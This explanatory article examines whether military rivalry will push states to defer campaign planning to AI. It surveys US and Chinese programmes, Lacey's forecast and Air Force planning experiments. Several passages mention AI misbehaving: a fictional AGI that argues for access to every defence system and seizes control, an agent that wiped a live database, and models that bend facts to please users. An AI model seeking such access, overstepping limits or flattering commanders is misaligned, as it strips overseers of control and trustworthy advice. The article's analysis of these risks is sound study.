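# Competitive pressure on rival militaries to defer to AI strategic judgment

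## What is the argument that rivals must defer to AI strategists?

Since about 2017, a number of officers, defence analysts and AI-safety researchers have claimed that military competition will push states to let AI systems plan their campaigns and distribute their forces, with human commanders following the plans rather than judging them. They argue that once one state gains an advantage this way, its rivals must do the same or lose. This claim about planning and command is separate from the better-known debate over whether autonomous weapons may select and attack particular targets, although the two debates share a vocabulary and many authors.

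### Campaign plans and the people who write them

A campaign plan turns a political aim into a sequence of military operations. Strategic judgment means deciding what a war or campaign should achieve by force, in what order, and at what risk. For example, if an enemy has seized a port, the government might decide to retake it before winter without drawing missile attacks on its own capital. Operational planning then works out which forces go where, when, and against what. The plan might be to wear down the air defences around the port for three weeks, cut the road that supplies the garrison, and attack from the landward side. Force allocation assigns the means. Of ninety fighter aircraft, fifty might go to the port and thirty stay over the capital, with ten in reserve. Whoever decides to keep thirty over the capital settles part of the strategy, because that number depends on a judgment about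 how likely a raid is and how much damage the government could bear.

Commanders of large forces plan with a staff of officers responsible for intelligence, operations, logistics and other functions. The staff studies the mission, drafts several courses of action (complete candidate plans), plays each out against the enemy's likely replies and compares the results. The commander picks or amends one, the staff writes the orders, and they repeat the process when the war departs from the plan. A decision-support system is software that analyses, ranks or proposes options during this process but leaves the formal choice to a person.

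The US Marine Corps' manual *Warfighting*, quoted in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, says that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation" and draws on experience, education and intelligence. Anyone who expects rivals to defer to AI strategists is assuming that this will stop being true.

### From advice to deference

A commander can hand over more or less of the planning. Four steps mark out the range.

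| Step | What the commander does with the AI's plan | Place in the loop | Deference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI as adviser | Weighs it beside the staff's own courses of action | In | No |
| 2. AI plan as the default | Adopts it unless the staff makes a case against it | In | Where nobody assesses it independently |
| 3. Human approval in form only | Signs it, with no time or means to change it | In | Yes |
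| 4. No human approval | Watches and can halt it, or has no part in it | On, or out | Yes |

Deference means adopting the AI's plan without an independent human assessment capable of changing it. It can begin at the second step. A staff that starts from the AI's plan may still test it against its own reading of the enemy and reject it, but a staff that is short of time or out of practice may only check it for typing errors. The two staffs look alike from outside. A military whose standard practice is to check only for typing errors has reached full deference, even if a general signs every order. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* draws a similar line. An AI recommendation may inform a commander's judgment, but command has failed when the recommendation replaces that judgment. Filler borrows the scholar Toni Erskine's description of this failure as abdication rather than delegation.

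The table's third column uses terms that come from the "OODA loop", US colonel John Boyd's name for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A human is in the loop when a person must approve each action, on the loop when a person can only intervene to stop it, and out of the loop when no person is involved. These terms describe a person's formal role but not whether that person exercises judgment. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, point out that a command system may formally keep humans in the loop while its users defer to flawed recommendations, especially under heavy time pressure. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. A government can therefore keep a promise to have a human in the loop even if its military defers fully to AI.

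### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. AI systems plan campaigns better than human staffs do, or at least faster.
2. The difference is large enough to decide wars.
3. A military gets the gain only by deferring, and loses it if humans keep real control of the plan.
4. Rivals can see the gain, and can copy the practice that produced it.
5. Losing a war is worse than the risks of deferring.

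If all five hold, a state that keeps human judgment in command is choosing defeat. If any one of them is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, if AI plans are much better but officers can easily check them, a prudent state will use the plans and still have officers check them. If the gain is real but other states can't see it, the first state to defer has an advantage, but its rivals feel no pressure to follow until war begins.

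A government that wrongly believed its rival had found a winning AI planner would feel the same pressure to defer to AI as one that was right, because states act on what they believe about one another. The argument can therefore be correct as a prediction that states will defer, even if it is unsound as advice that they should. Its proponents do not always make clear whether they are predicting or advising.

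### Lacey's last order

James Lacey's essay *Humanity's Last Order*, published in Small Wars Journal in August 2026, is the bluntest recent statement of the case. Lacey teaches at the Marine Corps War College, but the essay gives his own opinion, not the Corps'. He predicts that in American wars after 2030, AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the early engagements that settle the outcome. He claims that any military that insists on keeping humans in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose. He also argues that officers will need a deeper understanding of war than ever before, because the decisive battles will be over before anyone can learn from them.

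Lacey's third claim is about the role left to people. Teams of humans and AI systems would run thousands of simulations and give the most promising options to staff officers, who would assemble the "commander's intent" from them. That phrase now usually means a short statement of purpose, but Lacey expects the document to run to tens of thousands of pages and to be the commander's first and last order. AI agents at the tactical, operational and strategic levels would then interpret it and direct the forces, making campaign decisions that staffs make now. For example, if losses in the Taiwan Strait were very high, the agents might shift forces there from other regions or abandon operations in the Strait for better opportunities elsewhere. No person would approve the change, and Lacey thinks a side that slowed down to let a person intervene would have its forces shattered.

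Lacey keeps the decision to start a war in human hands, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before, but military systems would defend themselves without authorisation if an enemy struck first. Some of this might count as delegation. Filler argues that a commander who authorises a system to engage specified kinds of target within defined limits has delegated the execution and kept the responsibility. That argument is hard to extend to giving up the Taiwan Strait. Which part of a war to abandon depends on what the war is for, and officers writing before the war could only guess at the circumstances in which that choice would arise. From its first seconds, Lacey's war is at the fourth step of the scale above.

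Lacey's forecast depends on AI advancing from today's systems, which he calls narrow, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning models that perform every cognitive task at least as well as people. He also expects such models to improve themselves without human help. He estimates that AGI will arrive by 2035, a date he gets by doubling the most pessimistic forecast from the heads of AI companies. But he writes that it would make little difference to planners if AGI never came, because war is always a matter of "mathematical attrition" and the US military has enough recorded exercises and simulations to train something close to an AGI for warfighting alone. He says this system "may arrive before Christmas".

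These positions are hard to reconcile. A system trained on exercises learns whatever the exercises got wrong, and Lacey grants that even AGI systems may be brittle and collapse when they encounter something outside their training data. He proposes keeping a well-trained conventional force to continue the war if that happens, but this force would not help anyone catch the failure beforehand. He responds to the charge of science fiction by saying that officers also mocked Jan Bloch, who predicted endless trench warfare at the turn of the twentieth century, and that a scenario should be judged on whether it is plausible. That standard is reasonable, but a plausible scenario does not show that any military with humans on the loop *will* lose.

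Lacey's evidence from current wars is about targeting. By his account, Maven, the US military's system for fusing battlefield data, made targeting five times faster, the language model Claude added another tenfold increase, and American forces planned and carried out more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. Those numbers support the claim about speed but do not show that speed decides wars. Three days after Lacey's essay appeared, Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, reached a contrary verdict on the same war, judging that strategic air power had failed against Iran yet again, AI-aided or not.

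### Earlier versions

Lacey's scope is wider than his predecessors', but most of the reasoning is nearly a decade old. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (August 2017) reported on "On Hyperwar", an article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* by John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition. An extract in the magazine Force India defines hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the OODA loop, so that the response to each event is nearly instantaneous. Husain and Allen expected AI to minimise human decisions in "the vast majority of processches traditionally required to wage war", a phrase broad enough to include planning. Husain was a little more cautious in a later article for NDU Press (2021), which said automation would "eventually"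 minimise human control over most decisions.

Chinese officers were writing along similar lines. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) surveyed open Chinese-language sources on AI and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and found that some PLA thinkers foresaw a battlefield "singularity", a point at which the human mind can no longer keep pace with machine-speed combat. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, which did much to prompt this thinking. High-level PLA seminars followed, and one commentary likened the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander planning strategy. The PLA's Joint Staff Department called for AI in operational command, planning and decision support.

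The Chinese writing did not go nearly as far as Lacey, however. It described commanders moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop" while keeping ultimate authority, with humans doing the planning and machines the fighting. Kania found no official PLA strategy for AI at the time, and some Chinese authors were warning that AI was not "all powerful". Kania herself inferred that the PLA might be less reluctant than the Americans to take humans out of the loop, but she presented this only as a possibility.

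Her study also shows how closely the PLA was watching the United States. Its researchers followed American defence innovation, feared a "generational gap" between the two forces, and analysed Deep Green, a mid-2000s Pentagon research project to generate courses of action for commanders and predict their consequences. American writers now watch China in the same way. Filler describes how China's pursuit of faster decision cycles has heightened American fears that hesitation is a liability, to the point where speed seems necessary for survival. Writers on each side give the other's ambitions as the reason for haste, which is good evidence that the two sides watch each other but rather weak evidence that they copy each other.

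AI-safety researchers took up the same reasoning as a warning. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe a feedback loop in which AI quickens the pace of war, leaving people less time to decide well and making militaries need AI more. In their illustrative story, officials give AI systems intelligence about an opponent's arms and strategies and ask for the most promising plan. The answers are reliably better than human ones, so the systems gain influence. When a new weapon shortens warning times, leaders reluctantly hand over control of retaliation too. They would prefer that every country automated less, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back. Eventually, a false alarm sets off a war.

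The same paper has the clearest statement of premise 5. Leaders might believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, possibly leading to human extinction, and that refraining carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rational leader may take the 10 per cent risk. The figures are invented and concern weapons rather than plans, but we can use them to estimate how bad a leader must think defeat is for the risk to be worth taking. If extinction counts as a harm of 1, defeat as *d*, and every other outcome as 0, refraining has an expected harm of 0.99*d*. If going ahead leads to extinction one time in ten and otherwise to a war with even odds, its expected harm is 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.50 × *d*), or 0.10 + 0.45*d*. Going ahead therefore has less expected harm when *d* is above about 0.19, which means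 the leader thinks defeat is at least roughly a fifth as bad as human extinction.

Hardly any defeat in history comes near that threshold when measured in lives. Many do for a ruler who expects to die with the regime, and according to the paper, those who fight wars often see them as existential struggles. The result also depends heavily on the 99 per cent figure. If refraining meant a 60 per cent chance of losing, the threshold would rise to about two-thirds. Premise 5 therefore gets most of its support from premises 2 and 3, because the worse a military fares by keeping humans in command, the larger the gamble its leaders will accept.

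The argument keeps appearing in new forms. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) assumes that military leaders "will inevitably conclude" that AI should replace human operators, and suggests that each nation should insist that its adversaries keep human control. In a fictional scenario in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, an American AGI pleads for access to every defence system, arguing that only it can stop its Chinese counterpart. It takes control in May 2030. Within twelve hours the Chinese system responds, and the two destroy each other along with virtually all advanced technology.

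### The dissent

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, sees an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race. In an interview that Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he noted that scholars reserve the term "arms race" for above-normal defence spending driven by competition between two countries, and that AI accounts for about 1 per cent of the US defence budget by Bloomberg's estimate. He reckoned that Chinese and American AI companies are perhaps six to twelve months apart, while the US military is five or even ten years behind the best available AI, so the winner will be whoever learns to use the technology well. This bears on premise 4, because a rival may obtain an equally good model within the year and still need a decade to reorganise its staffs around it.

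Budgets are a poor guide to deference, though. A fighter programme costs billions, but a staff can stop questioning an AI's plans for free, with software it already has. Scharre doesn't dismiss the pressure either. He told Rodriguez that war is moving towards greater speed and automation, and that over several decades humans might come to resemble a coach on the sidelines, able to change the general guidance but unable to intervene in play. He also recalled Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions, but made them faster. Work's question relies only on the claim in premise 1 that machines are faster. Speed may matter less in planning a campaign than in shooting down a missile, and even some advocates of machine speed think so. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece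 in The Cipher Brief, calls human review both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage. But it limits its case to a narrow class of decisions, starting with cyber defence, and lists planning among the work in which humans still add real value.

Chin and colleagues question whether the threat is real. They warn against bringing AI into decisions about war in response to *perceived* threats, which the sellers of such tools may have hyped, and they suspect that talk of an AI race is partly rhetoric. One of the two writers on hyperwar ran an AI company, and Lacey takes his dates from the heads of other AI companies, though these interests don't prove the claims wrong. If governments believe the hype, the pressure on them is real whatever its source. Chin and colleagues take the danger seriously for this reason. They write that earlier weapons changed what armed forces could do, while AI also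 affects what they decide to do.

The premises need different kinds of evidence, so separate sections cover them. "Does AI plan campaigns better than staff officers, and would better plans decide a war?" covers premises 1 and 2. "How much does a military lose by keeping humans in command?" covers premise 3, that real human control forfeits the gain. Two sections cover premise 4, on rivals seeing and copying one another. "How much planning have armed forces handed to AI, and are they reacting to one another?" gives the present evidence, and "Have rivals been pushed into giving up command judgment before?" gives the historical evidence. Premise 5 weighs defeat against the risks of deferring. "When does competition become a race to the bottom?" examines that trade-off, and "Can an enemy exploit a military that fully defers to an AI planner?" examines one risk that could reverse it, since a planner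 that an opponent can predict might lose the war.

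## How much planning have armed forces handed to AI, and are they reacting to one another?

If rivals are already pushing one another to defer to AI, some armed forces should by now have given it a real share of campaign planning, and at least one should have done so because another did. Both are hard to establish because officials announce systems long before anyone uses them. A ministry can announce a planning system that no headquarters has received. It can then field the system, meaning install it and give officers access, but they may rarely open it and may ignore its output. A staff defers to the system only when it relies on it, so that without it the staff would write a different plan or none at all. Public sources contain a great deal about announcements, less about fielding and almost nothing about reliance.

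### The American programmes

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In the six-page memo, usually known as the AI Acceleration Strategy, Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and tells his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system does what its users want. This is close to premise 5, that losing is worse than the risks of deferring, but Hegseth is writing about adopting AI in general, not about giving up command.

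Most of the memo is about adopting AI faster. The newest commercial models must reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, and Hegseth lists testing and certification as barriers to AI, along with contracting and hiring. The Chief Digital and AI Office must measure how much people use each system and how it affects their missions, and future funding depends mainly on those measurements. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. These rules reward a headquarters for using an AI planner but do little to support an officer who wants a month to find out when it goes wrong.

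In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) agree that the old barriers should have been removed long ago, but argue that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. A June White House memorandum made assurance, or showing that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry say the White House gave no office that job and set aside no money for it. They expect fluent recommendations with precise coordinates to encourage officers to defer too much, but they also expect operators to distrust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and to work around it. If distrust turns out to be the stronger effect, hasty adoption will slow the move towards deference.

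Of the seven "pace-setting projects" in Hegseth's memo, only Agent Network has campaign planning in its description. It covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it. The Department of War launched it on 25 June 2026 with its commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The project uses software agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials say the agents should continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for the commander within seconds. Officials quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* added that the agents would speed up coordination that people now do by hand and recommend courses of action,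 with the commander making the decision.

Suppose an enemy fleet puts to sea two days earlier than expected. An AI agent might detect the departure, check it against the positions of friendly ships, and offer a commander three responses. One commander has a staff that has been following the same fleet, has thought of a fourth response, and can explain why two of the AI's three would fail. Another has only the AI's three responses and a minute to choose. Both are "in charge of every decision", as the department promises, but the second commander's approval is very close to a formality.

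The January memo gave campaign planning a prominent place, but the June launch announcement omits it and covers battle management, decision support and targeting. The department may have cut back the project or only its publicity. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, spoke of human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision, but the department has given no public assurance about who must assess an AI's campaign plan.

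At the launch, officials still described testing and operational evaluation as future work, so commanders did not necessarily have a finished tool. Hegseth had wanted a first demonstration of every pace-setting project within six months, by July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed that deadline and had said nothing since about the projects' progress.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token (a fragment of text) it reads or writes, and will make things up if a task needs more than its tokens allow. Dividing ninety aircraft among bases, targets and weeks may well be such a task, though an agent could pass the arithmetic to ordinary planning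 software. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, has seen them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he also cited a company whose agent wiped a live database. A Pentagon intelligence-security official outside the programme told Defense One that offices across the department were already deploying agents, and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

Many of those agents run on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models. The Chief Digital and AI Office, CDAO (2026), reported in June that more than 1.6 million people, a little over half of the three million Hegseth wanted to reach, had used the platform in its first six months and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. In August the department added a version of ChatGPT, which an article on headquarters staffs in the magazine War on the Rocks describes as a tool for document-heavy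 planning and logistics work. These totals don't distinguish an officer who looks up a leave regulation from one who asks for a plan of attack, and only the second might be deferring to AI, if nobody examines the draft.

Maven, the data-fusing system, has gone further. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every American combatant command (a headquarters responsible for a region of the world or a particular function) uses it. The Pentagon is turning it into a "program of record" with stable funding. Its best-documented wartime work, generating and ranking targets in Iran, covers only a small part of operational planning. Maven can rank a radar station above a fuel depot without being used to decide whether the air campaign should happen.

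Scale AI is developing Thunderforge, a system closer to campaign planning. Writing on the company's behalf in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) say that American war plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. They want agents to run thousands of simulations overnight and test each course of action, but they write that agents "will be designed" to do this and call today's systems prototypes. They also want the commander to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", the fourth step on the scale, which goes beyond anything the department has said in public about Agent Network.

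The War on the Rocks article proposes that the Pentagon choose one headquarters to test a smaller staff built around AI, which suggests that US forces have not yet reorganised themselves that way. In the planning experiment at Nellis Air Force Base on which the article draws, experienced officers still had to finish the AI-generated plans.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would focus on unmanned weapons and how to buy them. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), he justified it by saying that technology now changes faster than the department can purchase it. The command is still a concept, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, and the department must have a path to establishing it by 1 October 2027. The Senate would have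 to confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth described may need new legislation. The command's preparatory office will advise on investment, force structure and acquisition, and none of the office's listed tasks involves planning campaigns.

The Army's cyber headquarters offers a better view of how reliance on AI might grow. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described the process in October in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). His staff watches the AI agents work, retrains them where necessary, and decides every day or week what they may do alone. For now, a human remains in the loop for all of it. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it has no obvious stopping point, because each success becomes a reason to remove another check. Cyber teams can see within hours whether an agent blocked an intrusion,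 while AI that plans campaigns may not get a real test until a war.

### The Chinese programmes

The PLA calls its goal "intelligentised" warfare, meaning the use of AI to automate operations and decision-making. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) explains that Beijing made this an official part of its military modernisation in 2020, with a target date of 2035. On 30 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). His wording is much less urgent than that of Hegseth's memo.

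Chinese programmes are secret, so analysts look at what the PLA asks companies to build. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, read thousands of procurement requests from a three-year period. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises their findings. The PLA wants decision-support systems that will anticipate an enemy's movements and make up for its limited combat experience. Many requests set short development times, which suits cheap experiments. The requests show what the PLA wanted, but not whether contractors delivered it or commanders followed its advice. However, the researchers report that officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields and model enemy behaviour.

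The most striking Chinese claim also comes from a simulation. An Arabic-language report, Ean Libya's *«الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتقدم الصفوف.. تحول جذري بالجيش الصيني*, describes a "digital chief of staff" from China's National University of Defense Technology, which combines language models with live tactical maps. In a simulated amphibious landing with five PLA officers taking part, it reportedly reached decisions 43 per cent faster than officers with up to 12 years' experience, and stayed more than 90 per cent accurate under heavy jamming. The report doesn't define accuracy, and five officers are too few to support much of a conclusion. The developers say that battalions are already using the system. Even if that is true, a battalion is a unit of several hundred soldiers that carries out part of a higher command's plan, so this use would not amount to strategic planning.

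Some Chinese officers want to hand much more planning to AI. Syzov (2026) reports in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* that Major General Zhu, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in the journal *China Military Science* that algorithms should produce optimal plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. In another article in the same journal, authors from Zhu's university and the defence-technology university were more restrained. They wanted algorithms to help commanders process information and develop their own plans.

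The PLA's newspaper agrees with the second article. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Lim examines years of its coverage. According to a Ukrainian summary of his essay, UNIAN's *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи*, he counted 45 items that expressly affirmed the commander's right to the final decision in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The increase is hard to interpret without the total number of items about AI, because the newspaper may simply have written more about the subject. The counts do show that it kept repeating the caution during the AI boom. In June 2026 the newspaper also warned that models may alter the facts to match their users' biases, as Liu (2026) reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. A commander with such a model could keep full authority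 over the plan and still never hear an objection to it.

### Places on the scale

No public evidence shows that any military has reached the fourth step in campaign planning. Most of what officials describe fits the first step. Some staffs may have slipped to the second or third, but that depends on habits inside headquarters, and neither government publishes anything that would reveal them.

| System | Part in planning | How far it has got | Step on the scale |
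|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Network (US) | Recommends courses of action | Launched, with testing still to come in June 2026 | First, as described |
| GenAI.mil (US) | Searches and drafts documents | In wide use | First, or second where a staff accepts drafts unexamined |
| Maven (US) | Fuses data and ranks targets | In use in every combatant command and in war | Below campaign planning |
| Thunderforge (US) | Would simulate and compare plans | Prototype | First today; its maker wants the fourth |
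| Decision-support systems (China) | Would predict enemy moves and support commanders | Procurement requests and simulations | First, according to the PLA's newspaper |
| "Digital chief of staff" (China) | Proposes or carries out tactical solutions | Simulation; developers claim use by battalions | Unclear, and below campaign planning |

It is harder to tell how much planning other armed forces have handed to AI. Mishra and colleagues describe Ukraine's use of the American company Palantir's software to combine satellite imagery with secret intelligence, and Israel's use of the Lavender and Gospel systems. In both cases the software helps people find targets. NATO uses its version of Maven for surveillance and reconnaissance. None of these examples shows an AI deciding what a campaign should achieve or how to divide the forces.

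### Signs of reaction

Hegseth refers in his memo to an "AI arms race". Scharre objects to that label because AI takes up about 1 per cent of the US defence budget, though military spending on AI appears to be growing quickly worldwide. Mishra and colleagues cite estimates that it doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028, which implies growth of about a third every year from 2023. But the scholarly definition Scharre uses also requires competition between two countries to drive the spending, and a growth rate cannot establish that.

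The leaders' own statements give only modest support to the idea that the militaries are reacting to one another. Hegseth mentions "adversaries" and "the enemy" but names no country, and he attributes the race to the pace of commercial innovation in America's private sector. His order requires the department to install a new model within 30 days of a company releasing it, and this would still apply if the PLA abandoned AI. Xi also named no rival in the remarks that Varma reports.

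Other sources cite China more directly. Military Times attributes the Pentagon's growing interest in "decision advantage", the ability to decide faster and better than an enemy, to lessons from Ukraine and concern about a conflict with China. Tadross and Jonker, who are selling an AI planning tool, warn that a war with China might not give the United States two days to plan, let alone two years. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said at the same October conference as Eubank that bad actors might use AI to do harm whatever rules the United States adopts, so American operators need the same technology. He was talking about cyber operations, but the whole argument for deferring to AI uses the same reasoning. The Georgetown researchers conclude that Chinese leaders fear being overwhelmed in a fast-moving war, and premise 4 would predict such a fear of the other side's speed.

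Timing should help distinguish reaction from parallel development, because a military that is copying its rival should change its programmes after the rival demonstrates something. The Pentagon established Project Maven in April 2017 and China published its national AI plan that July, but three months is very little time to draft a national plan in response. AlphaGo's victory, which did more than any other event to influence PLA thinking, was a company's success at a board game rather than a military demonstration. The events of summer 2026 fit the theory of reaction a little better, since Xi's call and Zhu's article both came after American forces had used AI in Iran. Yet the procurement requests that the Georgetown researchers studied go back about three years, so the PLA was already seeking decision aids before that war. According to Mishra and colleagues, US forces used a planning tool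 called DART to organise the movement of people and supplies in the 1990s, long before China had a comparable system for them to fear.

The Autonomous Warfare Command is the clearest case of learning from somebody else's war. Hegseth cited Ukraine repeatedly, although in MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* he says the lesson is the ability to adapt, not the merit of any one drone. The results in Ukraine were plain to everyone. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) gives an estimate that drones account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. No comparable figure could exist for a planning system. If an army with an AI planner won a campaign, foreign analysts would struggle to separate the software's contribution from that of better troops, more ammunition or luck. Premise 4 therefore looks much stronger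 for drones than for planners.

### Motives at home

Each government also has reasons to adopt AI planning that have little to do with the other. In China the main reason is the quality of its officers. The Georgetown researchers found that political and military leaders do not trust their own chain of command. Lim's essay, as UNIAN summarises it, links this distrust to Xi's purges. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who headed the Joint Staff. That left only one of the six men who had joined Xi on the commission in 2022, and he had never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that only about a fifth of the PLA's key posts have permanent holders. He suggests that Xi may be betting that AI can repair damage done by his own system of political control.

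A leader with that motive would want an AI planner even if the United States had none. The two motives overlap, because inexperienced generals are mainly a problem if they may have to fight experienced ones, but they imply different ways to stop the process. An American promise to keep humans in command might reassure a PLA that was adopting AI out of fear of American speed, but it would not reassure a leadership that doubted its own generals. Such a leadership might also defer to AI sooner, since it would be giving AI plans to the officers least able to find the mistakes in them. Lim adds that officers who fear punishment may exaggerate their units' readiness. An AI that plans with those reports will treat weak units as strong, and its output may make the false figures look verified.

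American motives are partly commercial and bureaucratic. Hegseth's rules make offices compete with one another for money by adopting AI, whatever the PLA does. Companies that sell planning software benefit from the belief that Chinese planners will be faster. Industry leaders now also help produce the forecasts. According to MeriTalk, Hegseth chose Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of the arms maker Anduril, and former politician Newt Gingrich to lead a study of future warfare due in January 2027. These motives don't make fear of China insincere, but they do mean that American adoption would continue for some time if the fear went away.

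The two militaries may yet start reacting to each other, because each sees the other's announcements more easily than its actual use of AI. A Chinese analyst can read that American agents will work on everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", but cannot see whether anyone at the Pacific command's headquarters trusts them. A cautious analyst would probably assume that the agents work. An American reading Zhu's article cannot observe Chinese practice either, and might dismiss the PLA newspaper's 153 affirmations of the commander's final say as propaganda. Hegseth does not mention Chinese restraint in his memo.

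## Does AI plan campaigns better than staff officers, and would better plans decide a war?

Before deferring to an AI planner, a cautious government would want evidence that it plans campaigns better than the government's own staff, and that better plans win wars. There is little public evidence on either point. The best evidence on the first comes from a series of US Air Force experiments that compared software with military operators on small tactical problems. The best evidence on the second comes from the American air campaign against Iran in 2026, in which AI helped choose thousands of targets.

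### The Nellis experiments

The Air Force calls its experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each, software companies spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for one step of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. The Air Force then compares the results with what people achieve without the tools. A training squadron from Nellis Air Force Base hosts the events, and most of the published results come from Deb Henley, who writes for the public affairs office of the squadron's parent wing.

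The April 2025 round dealt with the actions a commander can take when something new appears on the battlefield, such as an enemy to attack or a unit to resupply. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the new tools. With the tools, their decisions took on average a seventh of the time. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as the humans did, with a similar error rate. Because the battle managers worked unaided first, practice may explain part of the gain.

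In July the task was to match a weapon to a target. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more than any commander could read. The tools were again about as accurate as the humans. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a Space Force general whose team led the round says that the software took about eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes. He adds that some of its options would not have worked, such as a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a cloudy day.

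The DASH-3 experiment, in September 2025, came closest to testing planning. Six company teams and one Air Force team built tools to generate courses of action, while American, British and Canadian operators did the same work by hand. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) lists some of the problems. They included standard Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike and rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, and tasks outside its standard work, such as investigating an odd electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The operators and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. The operators had an hour, and the Air Force deliberately kept them under stress.

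The evaluators judged whether each course of action was "viable and tactically valid", which War on the Rocks explains as meaning that it could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces available. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that operators typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48 per cent of their options passed. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options passed. Henley gives no scores for the other tools, so these figures compare the best software with the typical human.

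John Ohlund, the Air Force colonel in charge, supplied most of the caveats. The company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the narrative parts of the briefing into a form its software could process. Most of the operators knew little beyond air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training who had never worked with electronic warfare. The operators used unclassified imitations of their normal systems, and under pressure they forgot parts of the briefing that the software retained. The simulation could not handle weather properly, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute. One of the operators, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's output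 as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point.

The software was much faster in all three rounds. It was no more accurate in the first two, and the gain in quality appeared only in DASH-3, when the Air Force had taken the operators outside their training. The tools may also have improved by September, since many of the same companies came back. War also takes people outside their training, and under worse stress, which is a good reason to want such tools in an emergency. But a staff with months to prepare a campaign is in a very different position from a junior airman with an hour to protect a drifting ship.

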